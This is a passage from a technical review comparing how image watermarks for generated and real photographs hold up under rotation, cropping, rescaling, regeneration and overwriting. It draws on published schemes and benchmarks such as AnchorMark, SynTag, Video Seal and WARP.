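Other results suggest that much of the weakness lies in how the detector reads the noise. SyncSeal raised Tree-Ring's detection rate after a 30-degree rotation from zero to 94 percent by realigning the image before inversion. *ONRW* (Ding, Yan and colleagues, 2026) adjusts an image's starting noise until a trained extractor can read a 48-bit message from the pixels without inversion. On COCO photographs, the extractor read 93 percent of the bits after a 25-degree rotation and 94 percent after a quarter turn. This supports Yeh and colleagues' advice to avoid inversion when reading a mark, but not their advice to avoid diffusion when embedding one. Embedding takes about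 a minute per image. The method also uses simulated distortions, so its robustness comes partly from the training approach.

Yeh and colleagues have stronger evidence for a practical trade-off. A stronger pattern is easier to distinguish from ordinary noise, but the generator was trained to start from ordinary noise. When they doubled the strength of RingID's pattern, its FID, which measures how far generated images depart from a reference set (lower is better), rose from 45 to 429. Doubling the pattern in HSTR, a ring scheme from the same work as HSQR, raised FID from 45 to 188. These results rule out making the watermark much stronger, but they don't rule out choosing a better pattern.

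### Why tests of rotation disagree

Published detection rates for Tree-Ring after a 30-degree rotation range from zero to almost half:

| Test | False-positive rate | Images detected |
|---|---|---|
| Fernandez and colleagues | 1 in 100 | 0% |
| Yeh and colleagues, with StirMark | 1 in 100 | 23% |
| Qian and colleagues | 1 in a million | 27% |
| *Supplementary Material of SynTag* | 1 in a million | 46–48% |

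The threshold alone cannot explain these differences, because the tests with the stricter false-positive rate detected more images. The stricter rates are also harder to trust. Qian and colleagues used 500 prompts, far too few to measure a false-positive rate of one in a million, so a rate that low has to be calculated from a formula. Wen and colleagues' formula for Tree-Ring assumes that the coefficients recovered from an unmarked image follow a Gaussian distribution. Black corners in a rotated image could violate this assumption.

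Tree-Ring looked so robust at first because Wen and colleagues reported the AUC for each distortion, and a high AUC can accompany a low detection rate. In Yeh and colleagues' StirMark test at 30 degrees, Tree-Ring had an AUC of 0.89 but detected only 23 percent of images. Wen and colleagues also reported detection rates at a false-positive rate of 1 percent, but only as averages over unaltered images and six distortions. Rings averaged 69.4 percent and the random pattern 70.2 percent, so the rings' advantage under rotation did not give them a higher average.

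Detection also depends on the angle of rotation. A quarter turn needs no interpolation and leaves no blank corners, and Tree-Ring detected 99.5 percent of images after one in the StirMark test. The 75-degree rotation used by Wen and colleagues is 15 degrees short of a quarter turn, so it leaves blank corners covering only about 10 percent of a square frame, compared with 15 percent at 30 degrees. Blank corners can't fully explain the differences in detection, because they are equally large at 30 and 60 degrees, yet Qian and colleagues detected 27 percent of Tree-Ring images at 30 degrees and 51 percent at 60.

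What happens to the corners can matter more than the rotation. The image libraries that Yeh and colleagues used for their main tests keep the frame and blacken the corners by default. StirMark's usual rotation test instead crops to an upright rectangle without blank areas, which the detector then has to enlarge to its working size. For a square image, the enlargement factor is cos θ + sin θ, or 1.37 at 30 degrees. Rings tolerate rotation but not enlargement. Yeh and colleagues' StirMark results for RingID, arranged by enlargement, fit this explanation closely if the crop percentages refer to each side:

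| Operation | Enlargement | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Crop, 5% off | 1.05 | 1.00 |
| Rotation, 5° | 1.08 | 0.98 |
| Crop, 10% off | 1.11 | 0.83 |
| Rotation, 10° | 1.16 | 0.62 |
| Crop, 15% off | 1.18 | 0.55 |
| Rotation, 15° | 1.22 | 0.82 |
| Crop, 20% off | 1.25 | 0.83 |
| Crop, 25% off | 1.33 | 0.55 |
| Rotation, 30° | 1.37 | 0.47 |

For RingID, rotations and plain crops follow almost the same curve, including a partial recovery at an enlargement of about 1.25, where rings may happen to line up with others that have similar values. The rotation itself therefore seems to have done RingID little harm. In Qian and colleagues' rotation test, RingID detected 78 percent of images at 30 degrees, while in the StirMark test it detected 0.7 percent, even though that test allowed a far higher false-positive rate. Tree-Ring's results are less regular. It did better after rotations of 10 and 15 degrees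 than after crops with similar enlargement, but slightly worse after a rotation of 30 degrees.

The rings have fixed positions in cycles per frame, so the detector must first resize an image to the generator's working resolution. Detection also depends on the generator. On a diffusion model that works directly on pixels, at 256 by 256, Wen and colleagues' rings had an AUC of 0.975 after the same 75-degree rotation.

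One failure to reproduce Tree-Ring's robustness to rotation remains unexplained. In *Invisible Watermarks*, a 2024 student project at Carnegie Mellon University, Hwang, Woo and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.463 at 75 degrees, using 5,000 watermarked and 5,000 unmarked images. Changing the latent channel, the model version and the sampling method did not help. They suspected that rotating the pixels does not rotate the latent correspondingly. However, their result is very close to the 0.486 that Wen and colleagues obtained with a random pattern. Although they describe the key as circular, their program may have written something other than uniform rings.

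### Adding a reference to the noise

Qian and colleagues tested the disputed link between image and noise. They generated images from known noise, rotated them by known angles and inverted them back to noise. They compared the center of the recovered noise with copies of the original noise rotated to many candidate angles. The best match was at the true angle or the nearest candidate. The match was inexact, consistent with Yeh and colleagues' theorem, but it was good enough to reveal the angle. They also derived a limit on the mismatch from the errors of the encoder, the inversion and the round trip from noise to image and back. That limit can grow exponentially with the inversion's Lipschitz constants, so the experiment is better evidence.

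If the noise turns with the image, a designer can put a reference pattern in the noise and use it to undo the rotation. This abandons the original aim of avoiding realignment, but it allows a much larger payload than rings do. MaXsive, a 2025 scheme by Po-Yuan Mao, Cheng-Chang Tsai and Chun-Shien Lu, adds an X-shaped template to noise that carries a message much as Gaussian Shading's does. The detector uses the template to estimate rotation, scaling and translation. Tsai and Lu also co-wrote the paper that calls the limit intrinsic, and that paper lists MaXsive's correction step as an extra module.

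SynTag adds its synchronization signal when the generator decodes the latent into pixels. A trained network estimates the transformation from the altered image, and the program reverses it before inversion. To correct small remaining errors, the program also tries shifting the recovered noise by whole positions in each direction. According to the *Supplementary Material of SynTag*, these steps raised Gaussian Shading's detection rate with a 64-bit message from zero to 96–98 percent after a 30-degree rotation, and its bit accuracy from 60 to 94 percent. Tree-Ring's detection rate rose from 46–48 to 84–86 percent after the same rotation, and from about 21 to 95 percent after a 25 percent enlargement.

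Longer messages leave less room for repetition. With 256 bits, SynTag's accuracy averaged 79 percent over rotation, translation, scaling and shear, which is enough for detection but not for identification without strong error correction. The original procedure uses the expected message to choose among candidate readings, which raises the risk of false alarms. The supplement proposes error-correcting and error-detecting codes as an alternative. All the detection rates are multiples of 2 percent, which suggests only 50 images per test.

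AnchorMark needs no additional trained network. It reserves the central 16 by 16 positions of the latent for a reference pattern, called the anchor, and leaves the rest to an existing scheme. The anchor consists of waves that run around the center, cos(kφ + c) and sin(kφ + c), where φ is the angle around the center, k is 1 or 3, and c is a fixed offset. The wave with k = 1 has one crest per turn, so it identifies the angle unambiguously. The wave with k = 3 changes three times as fast and gives a more precise estimate. Qian and colleagues mix this pattern weakly into the noise and restore each channel's original mean and spread.

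Reading proceeds from a rough estimate to a precise one:

1. The program inverts the altered image once and compares its center with the anchor, first at steps of 5 degrees and then at steps of 1 degree around the best match.
2. It rotates the image back by angles within 2 degrees of this estimate, at steps of half a degree, and inverts each version.
3. It decodes the message from each and keeps the reading with the highest confidence.

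The next table compares Gaussian Shading with and without the anchor. Each pair gives the detection rate at a false-positive rate of one in a million, followed by the bit accuracy for 256 bits.

| Rotation, both directions | Gaussian Shading | With AnchorMark |
|---|---|---|
| 5° | 1.4% / 57% | 99.0% / 97.5% |
| 10° | 0% / 55% | 100% / 98.2% |
| 30° | 0% / 50% | 100% / 98.0% |
| 60° | 0% / 50% | 99.6% / 96.9% |

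Picking the best of nine readings can raise the false-positive rate up to ninefold. Adjusting the threshold for this would hardly change the result, however, because about 97 percent of the 256 bits were correct. The anchor raised FID from 58.1 to 59.3, a difference not much larger than the measurement's own variation.

Qian and colleagues also combined a rotation of 15, 30 or 45 degrees with one randomly chosen second change: enlargement by a quarter, shrinking by a tenth, JPEG compression, noise or blur. They ran this test on four generators, with Gaussian Shading and with ShapeMark, their own earlier scheme for writing messages into starting noise. Detection was at least 99.7 percent in every case, and bit accuracy was as follows:

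| Generator | Gaussian Shading with AnchorMark | ShapeMark with AnchorMark |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 96.4% | 97.7% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 96.0% | 97.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 95.3% | 96.4% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 94.5% | 96.8% |

Gaussian Shading still reached 94 percent accuracy when a random pattern replaced the waves, so the method depends more on the noise turning with the image than on the anchor's shape. But AnchorMark searches only over angles. Its tests include no translation, perspective change or separate crop, and a crop that keeps one corner of the image would remove the anchor.

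## Does training cure misalignment?

In September 2026, Bistroń and Piotrowski retrained an extractor on rotated images to test whether training is enough for it to read new ones, or whether the image must first be realigned so that the bits are where the extractor looks for them. Its error rate hardly changed, and they concluded that the remedy is synchronization, not more training. Their measurements show clearly that displacement causes the errors, but they are much weaker evidence that training can't fix them.

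### A message laid out as a mosaic

*Efficient Video Watermarking Algorithm Based on Convolutional Neural Networks* (Bistroń and Piotrowski, 2023) describes a scheme that turns a message into a picture of 256 by 256 pixels, divided into squares that are black for 0 and white for 1. The embedder hides this picture in the brightness of a photograph. The extractor recovers an imperfect copy, and a program averages the pixels in each square to decide which bit it holds. Because the squares are fixed, the program cannot track a bit that has moved.

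For the 2026 experiments, Bistroń and Piotrowski trained separate versions for 64, 256, 1,024 and 16,384 bits, all without distorted images. The watermarked images had a PSNR of 36 to 39.5 decibels. The test used 1,000 photographs from the COCO collection. Error rates on a second collection of 100 images differed from the COCO results by only half a percentage point on average.

### How far a rotation moves the bits

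A corner of the image is 128√2, or about 181, pixels from the center. Rotation by an angle θ moves a point at distance r by

2r × sin(θ / 2)

A 5-degree rotation moves a corner about 16 pixels, half the width of a square in the 64-bit version. A 10-degree rotation moves it about 32 pixels, a full square. The measured error rate was 2.1 percent at 5 degrees and 22.1 percent at 10 degrees, so doubling the angle increased the errors about tenfold.

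The averaging step explains the jump. The average over a square still gives the right bit if more than half of what lies in the square after the rotation belongs there. At 5 degrees, this is true of all 64 squares except the four at the corners, which fall just short. At 10 degrees, about 40 squares fall short, though some still give the right bit because the neighboring bits that have moved in happen to match. If the bits are random and equally strong, the predicted error rate is below 1 percent at 5 degrees and 21 to 23 percent at 10 degrees, depending on what the blank corners contribute. Displacement alone therefore accounts for nearly all the damage at 10 degrees.

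Smaller squares fail sooner, as the error rates show:

| Payload (bits) | Square width (pixels) | Bits per square | No change | Rotation, 10° | Crop to 80% of area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 32 | 1 | 0.01% | 22.1% | 18.3% |
| 256 | 16 | 1 | 0.01% | 44.0% | 37.3% |
| 1,024 | 8 | 1 | 0.01% | 49.1% | 46.1% |
| 16,384 | 2 | 1 | 0.06% | 50.0% | 49.9% |
| 4,096 | 8 | 4 | 2.8% | 49.8% | 48.8% |

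The last row is a control. In the first four versions, the squares shrink as the payload grows, so either change could be raising the error rate after rotation. The control uses 16 shades of gray to put four bits in each square, which quadruples the payload of the 1,024-bit version without changing the square size. Its error rate was barely higher.

This control is weak, as Bistroń and Piotrowski partly acknowledge, because both versions were already close to guessing and had little room to get worse. A 128-bit version they trained in 2023 may be a better control. It stores two bits in each 32-pixel square, the same square size as in the 64-bit version, and misread only about 0.1 percent of bits in undistorted images. If square size is what matters, its error rate after a 10-degree rotation should be much closer to 22 percent than to 44.

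Strengthening the watermark does not solve the problem, because it also strengthens the neighboring bits. The scheme also tolerates little change in strength. With 64 bits, the error rate on undistorted images stayed below 0.1 percent up to 1.5 times the trained strength, but with 16,384 bits it exceeded 0.1 percent at every tested strength except the trained one.

### Damage to the picture and damage to the message

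Bistroń and Piotrowski compared attacks in pairs to separate the effect of displacement from that of general damage. The table gives the PSNR between the watermarked image and its altered copy, and the error rate of the 64-bit version.

| Attack | PSNR (dB) | Bits misread |
|---|---|---|
| Halving the brightness | 12.2 | 0.01% |
| Cropping to half the area | 12.2 | 49.3% |
| Inverting the bright pixels | 11.4 | 2.3% |
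| Rotation, 30° | 11.7 | 49.5% |
| Blanking a fifth of the image | 18.7 | 9.0% |
| Rescaling to 0.7 | 29.4 | 47.5% |

Across 31 attacks, the rank correlation between pixel damage and error rate was −0.06, or practically none. A correlation of 1 would mean that ranking the attacks by either measure gives the same order.

The last pair doesn't belong in the argument, because rescaling to 0.7 probably leaves the squares in place, as Bistroń and Piotrowski accept for rescaling to 0.9 and 1.5. The PSNR of 29 decibels suggests that the program shrank the image and then enlarged it to its original size, which puts every square back in place. The crops and rotations, which do move the picture, scored between 12 and 15 decibels.

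### Why mild rescaling does so much harm

Rescaling to 0.9 caused a 23 percent error rate in the 64-bit version, about the same as a 10-degree rotation, even though the squares stayed in place. The size of the squares does not obviously explain this. If the embedder simply made a 32-pixel square slightly lighter or darker, a little softening would affect only its edges.

After a mild blur, the extractor did no better than chance at all four payloads, whether the squares were 32 pixels wide or 2. The embedder therefore probably marks each square with a fine texture. Training did not discourage this, because it included no images that had lost their fine detail. A 5-degree rotation did much less harm, possibly because rotation interpolates the image only once and does not shrink it.

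Softening can't be the whole explanation, however. Retraining an extractor on blur and color changes cut its error rate under blur from 49 to 7.5 percent but raised its error rate after rescaling to 0.9 from 23 to 37 percent. Bistroń and Piotrowski suggest that the retraining left less margin for reading squares softened by resampling. Another possibility is that rescaling alters the texture unevenly. At a scale of 0.9, some new pixels fall almost exactly on old ones and others fall halfway between them, so the texture stays sharp in some places and fades in others. Shrinking without proper smoothing can also cause aliasing. Training on uniform blur would not have exposed the extractor to either effect.

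### The retraining test

Bistroń and Piotrowski kept the weights of the 64-bit embedder fixed and compared three extractors. The original was trained without distortions. The second was retrained on blur and changes of color and brightness. The third was retrained on these and on rotations of up to 10 degrees, shrinking to between 80 and 100 percent of full size, and perspective changes. The table gives the share of bits each extractor misread.

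| Attack | Original | Retrained without geometry | Retrained with geometry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation, 5° | 2.12% | 2.02% | 1.84% |
| Rotation, 10° | 22.1% | 22.1% | 21.8% |
| Rotation, 30° | 49.5% | 49.6% | 49.2% |
| Rescaling to 0.9 | 23.4% | 36.9% | 20.5% |
| Crop to 80% of area | 18.3% | 19.9% | 17.2% |
| Doubling the contrast | 7.8% | 8.3% | 9.4% |
| Blur | 48.9% | 7.5% | 23.7% |

At 5 degrees, the original extractor already read 98 percent of the bits, so there was little room for improvement. But at 10 degrees, the edge of the training range, it misread more than a fifth of them, and training on rotations corrected almost none of these errors. The improvement under blur shows that the retraining procedure could work.

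But the extractor also learned little about rescaling to 0.9, which was within its training range and leaves the squares in place. JPEG compression doesn't move the squares either, yet an extractor retrained on JPEG images misread 40 percent of the bits at a quality setting of 75, which was part of its training, compared with 29 percent for the original. Whatever prevented the extractor from learning these distortions could also have prevented it from learning rotation, so its failure on rotation can't be attributed to misalignment alone.

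Bistroń and Piotrowski themselves blame the frozen embedder for the failure on compression. It had not been trained on compressed images, so it had not learned to put the message where compression would preserve it. The same objection applies to rotation, since a frozen embedder cannot learn a pattern that is easier to read after rotation.

The extractor's design may have been another obstacle. The 2023 version took its networks from *Invisible Steganography via Generative Adversarial Networks* (Zhang, Dong and Liu, 2018), which describes a way to hide one picture inside another. The extractor in that paper has five layers of 3-by-3 filters, so each pixel of the recovered mosaic depends on a patch only 11 pixels wide. A 10-degree rotation moves the outer squares much further than that, so an extractor with this design can't detect that the whole image has rotated or retrieve a bit from its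 new position. Bistroń and Piotrowski don't say whether the 2026 extractor has the same layers. If it does, no amount of training could have made it pass the test.

### Schemes that train both networks and spread each bit

Video Seal differs on both points. Fernandez and colleagues represent each bit by a list of numbers, average the lists across the message, and copy the result to every position of a 32-by-32 grid inside the embedder. The extractor combines evidence from the whole image before it decodes any bit, so a shift doesn't replace one bit with its neighbor, as it does in the mosaic. They also trained the embedder with transformed images, then froze it and continued training the extractor, which improved accuracy further. Freezing an embedder therefore isn't harmful in itself if it has already learned to cope with distortions.

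In *We Can Hide More Bits*, Petrov, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) enlarged this design to carry 1,024 bits and called the result Chunky Seal. The next table compares bit accuracy on COCO photographs with the mosaic scheme's results. The paper's crop sizes appear to be percentages of each side's length, so the table uses its 71 percent crop, which keeps about half the area.

| Scheme | Payload (bits) | Rotation, 5° | Rotation, 10° | Rotation, 30° | Crop to half the area |
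|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chunky Seal | 1,024 | 97.1% | 94.5% | 50.6% | 93.7% |
| Video Seal | 256 | 99.1% | 97.6% | 50.8% | 81.4% |
| TrustMark | 100 | 65.3% | 51.9% | 50.1% | 54.8% |
| MBRS | 256 | 50.0% | 49.9% | 49.6% | 49.8% |
| Mosaic scheme | 64 | 97.9% | 77.9% | 50.5% | 50.7% |
| Mosaic scheme | 1,024 | – | 50.9% | 50.1% | 49.8% |

With the same payload and the same 10-degree rotation, Chunky Seal read 94.5 percent of the bits correctly, while the mosaic scheme did no better than chance. Chunky Seal's watermark was also fainter, with a PSNR of 44 decibels compared with 38. Training can therefore overcome a displacement that makes a scheme with fixed addresses unreadable. However, Chunky Seal's embedder has about a billion weights, roughly ninety times as many as Video Seal's.

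Petrov and colleagues also calculated how large a message an image can carry after rotation. Their most cautious estimate is about 14,700 bits for a color image of 256 by 256 pixels rotated by 30 degrees, at a PSNR of 42 decibels. They calculated this for tiny images and scaled it up. The estimate also covers only one fixed rotation at a time, so it leaves out the difficulty of not knowing the angle. Still, it suggests that limited capacity does not explain the failures at 30 degrees.

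Those failures count against training, at least in part. Video Seal was trained on rotations of up to 10 degrees, and at 30 degrees it did no better than chance. Yet it read 83 percent of the bits correctly after a 90-degree rotation, far outside its training range, while Chunky Seal read only 56 percent. *Rotation-Invariant Spherical Watermarking* reports similarly uneven results for images on a sphere. Training on rotations helped at some angles but not others, while a scheme with built-in invariance stayed almost perfect at every angle tested.

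Training on a wider range of misalignments can extend the range a watermark tolerates. In the CASIAL comparison, a 64-bit Video Seal retrained on rotations of up to 45 degrees read 97 percent of the bits. MBRS, which ties bits to image regions, received the same training but remained among the weaker schemes. This suggests that the layout of the message matters as well as the training, but the two schemes differ in too many other ways to be sure.

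Bistroń and Piotrowski find support for their conclusion in diffusion watermarks that assign bits to positions in the starting noise. In tests reported in *AnchorMark*, two such schemes, Gaussian Shading and ShapeMark, decoded messages from rotated images little better than chance without realignment. Neither scheme had been trained to withstand rotation, so these tests confirm that displacement harms decoding, but they don't show whether training could prevent this.

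### An experiment that could decide

The missing experiment would vary the bit layout and the embedder's training separately. Researchers could train four versions of a 64-bit scheme, two with the mosaic layout and two with every bit spread across the image. In each pair, one embedder would be trained on undistorted images and then frozen, while the other would train on rotated images together with its extractor. All four versions would need to produce images of the same visual quality and use an extractor that can compare distant parts of the image.

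If the mosaic scheme learned to read images rotated by 10 degrees once its embedder was free to change, freezing the embedder would have been the problem. If only the spread-out versions learned, the problem would be the fixed addresses. Omitting a range of angles from training, such as 10 to 20 degrees, and testing at 15 would show whether the networks had learned to handle rotation in general or only the angles they were trained on.

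Each version should also be tested on rotated images that have been turned back by the true angle. This gives the best result realignment could achieve, which training would have to match to make realignment unnecessary. Bistroń and Piotrowski recommend synchronization but did not try it on their own scheme. Fernandez and colleagues showed with SyncSeal that synchronization can recover other watermarks, but turning an image back interpolates it a second time. Even perfect realignment might not be enough, then, for a watermark that loses almost a quarter of its bits when an image is shrunk by a tenth and restored to its original size.

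## Which schemes survive when all are tested alike?

Most of the results so far come from researchers who tested their own scheme on images and settings they chose. In WARP, Abud and colleagues ran the same attacks on 32 schemes. They found that misalignment is a weakness of most watermark families, including many that survive ordinary processing well.

### How WARP tests

WARP covers 26 post-hoc and 6 generation-time schemes, dating from 2007 to 2025, and 34 attacks. The main tests use 1,000 photographs from COCO and 1,000 generated images from DiffusionDB. Abud and colleagues processed more than 2.8 million images in all. They used the developers' released weights without retraining, and wrote their own versions of three older schemes that had no public code, including DFT-Circle.

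The main measure is the detection rate at a false-positive rate of 0.01 percent, or one false alarm in 10,000 unmarked images. By the coin-flip formula, detection then requires 26 matching bits in a 30-bit message, 69 in a 100-bit message, about 62 percent of the bits in a 256-bit message and about 56 percent in a 1,024-bit message. HiDDeN uses only 30 bits, so it tolerates few wrong ones. Its detection rate over all attacks fell from 82 percent at a false-positive rate of one in ten to 1 percent at one in 100 million, where all 30 bits must match.

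Few of WARP's attacks are geometric, so an average over all of them depends mostly on how a scheme copes with noise, compression and deliberate removal. The geometric attacks include resizing, central cropping, a sideways shift and rotations of 30 and 90 degrees. Another attack imitates a photo of a screen by combining a slight perspective change with shrinking, noise and compression. There is no flip or shear, and 30 degrees is the only angle that requires interpolation. By comparison, *SpecGuard* (2025) describes a test of StegaStamp, Stable Signature and Tree-Ring with rotations from 9 to 45 degrees.

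### Why 30 degrees is so damaging

Many schemes in WARP that withstand JPEG compression, noise and moderate cropping fail after a 30-degree rotation. Compression leaves the watermark in place, but the rotation moves each point by about half its distance from the center. At a working size of 256 by 256 pixels, the corners move 94 pixels, and only about 1 percent of the picture moves less than 8 pixels. After a 5-degree rotation, 40 percent of the picture moves less than 8 pixels.

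Watermarks survive compression better in high-resolution images, but resolution should not help against rotation. Abud and colleagues repeated their tests on five image collections, ranging from 299 by 299 to about 2,040 by 1,300 pixels. After strong JPEG compression, the average bit error rate was 20 percent for the smallest images and 7 percent for the largest. They explain that most extractors shrink the image first, which averages out small errors in neighboring pixels. Averaging cannot correct a rotation, because it moves the watermark by the same fraction of the frame at any resolution.

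DWSF, MaskWM and DFT-Circle did better than most under rotation, which Abud and colleagues attribute to explicit synchronization. The three schemes work differently:

- DWSF finds its square blocks and calculates the rotation from their outlines.
- DFT-Circle, a zero-bit scheme from 2011, writes its pattern around a circle in the image's Fourier transform. Rotation only moves the pattern along the circle, so a detector can search for it at every angle.
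- MaskWM, from 2025, carries up to 128 bits and estimates which part of an image is watermarked.

MaskWM's advantage is the hardest to explain, because finding a region does not reveal its orientation. MaskWM's synchronization also seems incomplete, since adding SyncSeal considerably improved its results under rotation in tests by Yao and colleagues.

Pixel Seal partly survived rotation, more likely because Souček and colleagues trained it on geometrically transformed images than because of the "adversarial training" that Abud and colleagues credit. The adversary in that training looks for visible traces of the watermark and has nothing to do with rotation. *Pixel Seal* reports that removing it slightly raised average bit accuracy under geometric changes, from 93 to 95 percent.

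### What robustness costs

The next table lists WARP's findings alongside payload and loss of image quality. Kazempourradi and colleagues measured PSNR on 85 images. Generation-time schemes have no original photograph to compare with, so the table gives FID with the watermark and, in brackets, without it. Abud and colleagues measured FID on 5,000 images per scheme. The generators differ, so only the change in FID within each row is meaningful.

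| Scheme | Payload | Visual cost | Finding in WARP |
|---|---|---|---|
| StegaStamp | 100 bits | Lowest PSNR and SSIM in WARP | Most robust post-hoc scheme on average |
| Pixel Seal | 256 bits | 45.9 dB | Good balance; partly survives rotation |
| InvisMark | 100 bits | 50.1 dB | Least visible of the schemes with competitive robustness |
| Chunky Seal | 1,024 bits | 44.4 dB | No more robust than Pixel Seal or Video Seal |
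| Stable Signature | 48 bits | FID 23.3 (23.5) | Withstands overwriting |
| Gaussian Shading | 256 bits | FID 25.2 (25.3) | Among the best against regeneration |
| MaXsive | Tested as zero-bit | FID 25.4 (25.3) | Among the best against regeneration |

StegaStamp leads partly because its watermark is stronger. WARP tests each scheme at its released strength rather than at equal visual quality, and StegaStamp changes the image more than any other scheme. Robust-Wide, a 64-bit scheme designed to survive edits made by text instruction, was similarly robust. Both schemes misread about 8 to 11 percent of bits on average in each of the five collections.

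The effect of visibility is clearer within a single design. Souček and colleagues trained versions of Pixel Seal with different penalties for visible traces. Raising PSNR from 46.2 to 50.1 decibels lowered average bit accuracy under geometric changes from 95 to 90 percent. The same increase lowered accuracy from 96 to 86 percent when cropping was combined with darkening and compression.

InvisMark's watermark is very hard to see, but its robustness is uneven. *Pixel Seal* reports that, on generated images, InvisMark read 94 percent of its bits after cropping, darkening and compression combined, compared with 91 percent for Pixel Seal. Under geometric changes alone, InvisMark averaged 77 percent and Pixel Seal 95. InvisMark's errors therefore probably come mostly from geometric changes other than cropping.

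Because its message is long, Chunky Seal can misread more than 40 percent of its bits and still pass WARP's detection threshold, yet it was no more robust than schemes with a quarter of its payload. When more bits share the same faint pattern, each bit is easier to damage. A more efficient code can help. Gesny and Giboulot report that their September 2026 scheme has about 2.5 times Pixel Seal's capacity under geometric changes.

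Generation-time watermarks hardly affected FID. Only Stable Signature noticeably lowered a separate automatic quality score, by about 4 percent of the score's range. This may be because the scheme retrains part of the generator.

### When another model redraws the image

Regeneration, in which a generative model redraws the image, damaged watermarks even more than rotation did. It requires a suitable model but no knowledge of the watermark. With FLUX, a recent image generator, regeneration pushed most post-hoc schemes toward a 50 percent bit error rate. The regenerated images scored as well as or better than the watermarked ones on measures that judge an image by itself, although they differed noticeably from the originals.

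Large images offered little protection against regeneration. In WARP, the average error rate after the attack was 37 percent on the smallest images and 31 percent on the largest. Regeneration replaces the picture's content instead of adding small errors that the extractor could average out.

Gaussian Shading and MaXsive survived regeneration much better. A likely reason is that both put the watermark in the generator's starting noise, which influences the picture's overall composition. A redrawn copy loses fine pixel patterns but keeps much of the composition, so inversion can still recover part of the noise. This reasoning does not apply to Stable Signature, whose extractor reads a pattern in the finished pixels. Abud and colleagues' advice to use generation-time watermarks against regeneration is therefore better supported for watermarks in the starting noise than for the whole category.

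However, these watermarks are very vulnerable to geometric changes. Qian and colleagues found that rotating an image by only 5 degrees makes Gaussian Shading almost undetectable, so the watermark can survive redrawing by an AI model but be lost when someone straightens a tilted image.

Weakness to geometric transformations seems easier to repair than weakness to regeneration. AnchorMark's reference pattern lets Gaussian Shading survive rotation, and MaXsive already includes a template. Adding a faint reference pattern to a post-hoc watermark would probably not help it survive regeneration, because the regenerating model would erase both. If regeneration is a concern, a watermark in the noise, combined with a reference pattern, seems the stronger choice for newly generated images.

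### Writing one watermark over another

Abud and colleagues also used each of the 26 post-hoc schemes to write a second watermark over images that already carried one. This takes one pass through a published embedder and does not require the first scheme's extractor or message. The person adding the second watermark may not know that the image is already marked.

Most watermarks survived the addition of a second watermark from a different scheme. The schemes that lost the most bits, such as HiDDeN and DWT-DCT (an older scheme that writes into frequency coefficients), were already weak against other attacks. HiDDeN, StegaStamp, PIMoG and MaskWM did the most damage as second watermarks, and they also tended to be the most visible. The damage also depended on the pairing. StegaStamp did more damage than PIMoG overall, but PIMoG erased DWT-DCT-SVD, another older frequency scheme, and StegaStamp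 did not. Abud and colleagues suspect that two watermarks interfere less when they use different frequencies.

Applying the same scheme twice was much more harmful, and for most schemes the second watermark effectively erased the first. A scheme with a key could survive this if the second watermark used a different key, but only DCT-CAISS, an older scheme that spreads its message over many frequencies, resisted strongly. Most neural post-hoc schemes have no key, so anyone with a public embedder can replace the owner's message.

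Overwriting, which adds a second watermark, had almost no effect on generation-time watermarks. Stable Signature uses HiDDeN's extractor, yet it survived even when the matching HiDDeN embedder added the second watermark. The exception was METR, a 10-bit ring-based scheme, whose detection rate fell slightly but consistently.

WARP also includes attacks built to remove watermarks. The most efficient was WMForger, which needs one watermarked image and no access to the extractor. As its strength increased, bit accuracy fell to chance for nearly every scheme at a similar, moderate level of visual change. DCT-CAISS was again the exception, with an error rate of about 35 percent at the strongest setting. Rotation takes almost no computation and leaves the picture's quality largely intact, but the tilt is obvious.

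### A benchmark for content provenance

In October 2026, Kazempourradi and colleagues published a narrower benchmark, which tests whether openly available watermarks can link a media file back to its C2PA record after routine processing. C2PA is an industry standard that attaches a signed record of origin to a file, but platforms often strip the record on upload. A watermark can carry an identifier that leads back to the record.

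For images, it covers 25 settings, meaning combinations of a scheme and an embedding strength, on 85 images. A setting qualifies if it meets three conditions:

1. The license for both the code and the trained weights allows commercial use.
2. Bit accuracy after JPEG compression at quality 75 is at least 95 percent, both overall and in the worst-performing group of images.
3. There is acceptable evidence of a low false-positive rate.

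Eighteen settings qualified: three of Pixel Seal, two of Video Seal, two of WAM, ten of TrustMark and one of DWT-DCT-SVD. RivaGAN recovered 99.6 percent of its bits after compression but did not qualify because its weights lacked a clear license. InvisMark had no stated license for its weights, and its accuracy was too low, at 92 percent. Chunky Seal was openly licensed, but its average accuracy of 93 percent was also too low.

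Small photographs caused many of the failures. Most neural schemes did worst on a set of 24 Kodak photographs, each 768 by 512 pixels. A photograph of that size has 1,536 pixels per bit for a 256-bit message but only 384 per bit for Chunky Seal's 1,024-bit message. Chunky Seal's accuracy on this group was 79 percent. At a strength of 0.125, Pixel Seal passed overall with 96.5 percent but failed on the Kodak photographs with 93.6 percent. At 0.15 it passed both tests. Image size matters for much the same reason as in WARP. A larger image gives the extractor more pixels to average, so it can cancel more of the errors from compression.

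A scheme can qualify without being able to return an exact identifier. At strength 0.15, Pixel Seal read 98.8 percent of its bits correctly after compression, and every image passed the test for an expected message, but all 256 bits were correct in only 32 percent of images. At the default strength of 0.2, that share rose to 77 percent. TrustMark at its default strength recovered the exact message from every image in three of its four versions, because its error-correcting code repaired the remaining errors.

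A setting can also qualify without being robust to geometric transformations. All the qualifying settings survived shrinking to 75 and 50 percent, but cropping to half the width and height reduced bit accuracy to chance for TrustMark and Video Seal. After the same crop, Pixel Seal at 0.15 still recovered 83 percent of its bits, enough for easy detection, and WAM recovered 96 percent. WAM's extractor estimates which pixels carry the watermark, which may help it use the part of the image that remains.

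The main image test did not include rotation, but a second experiment did. Kazempourradi and colleagues marked product photographs with TrustMark-Q, the standard-design version with the best image quality, and applied 35 transformations. TrustMark-Q returned the exact identifier for 62 percent of the altered copies. It often survived a perspective change but failed after a 5-degree rotation or a skew. Combining it with DINOv2, a network that recognizes an image by comparing it with stored copies, raised coverage to 69 percent. Neither method survived large crops or rotations of 15 degrees or more.

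Results were better for video. Video Seal passed the test for an expected message in 92 percent of altered clips, including those with crops, flips and rotations. Its extractor averages outputs over all frames, so evidence too weak to use in one frame can add up over a whole clip. The result is therefore a poor guide to how Video Seal performs on single images.

### Results by transformation

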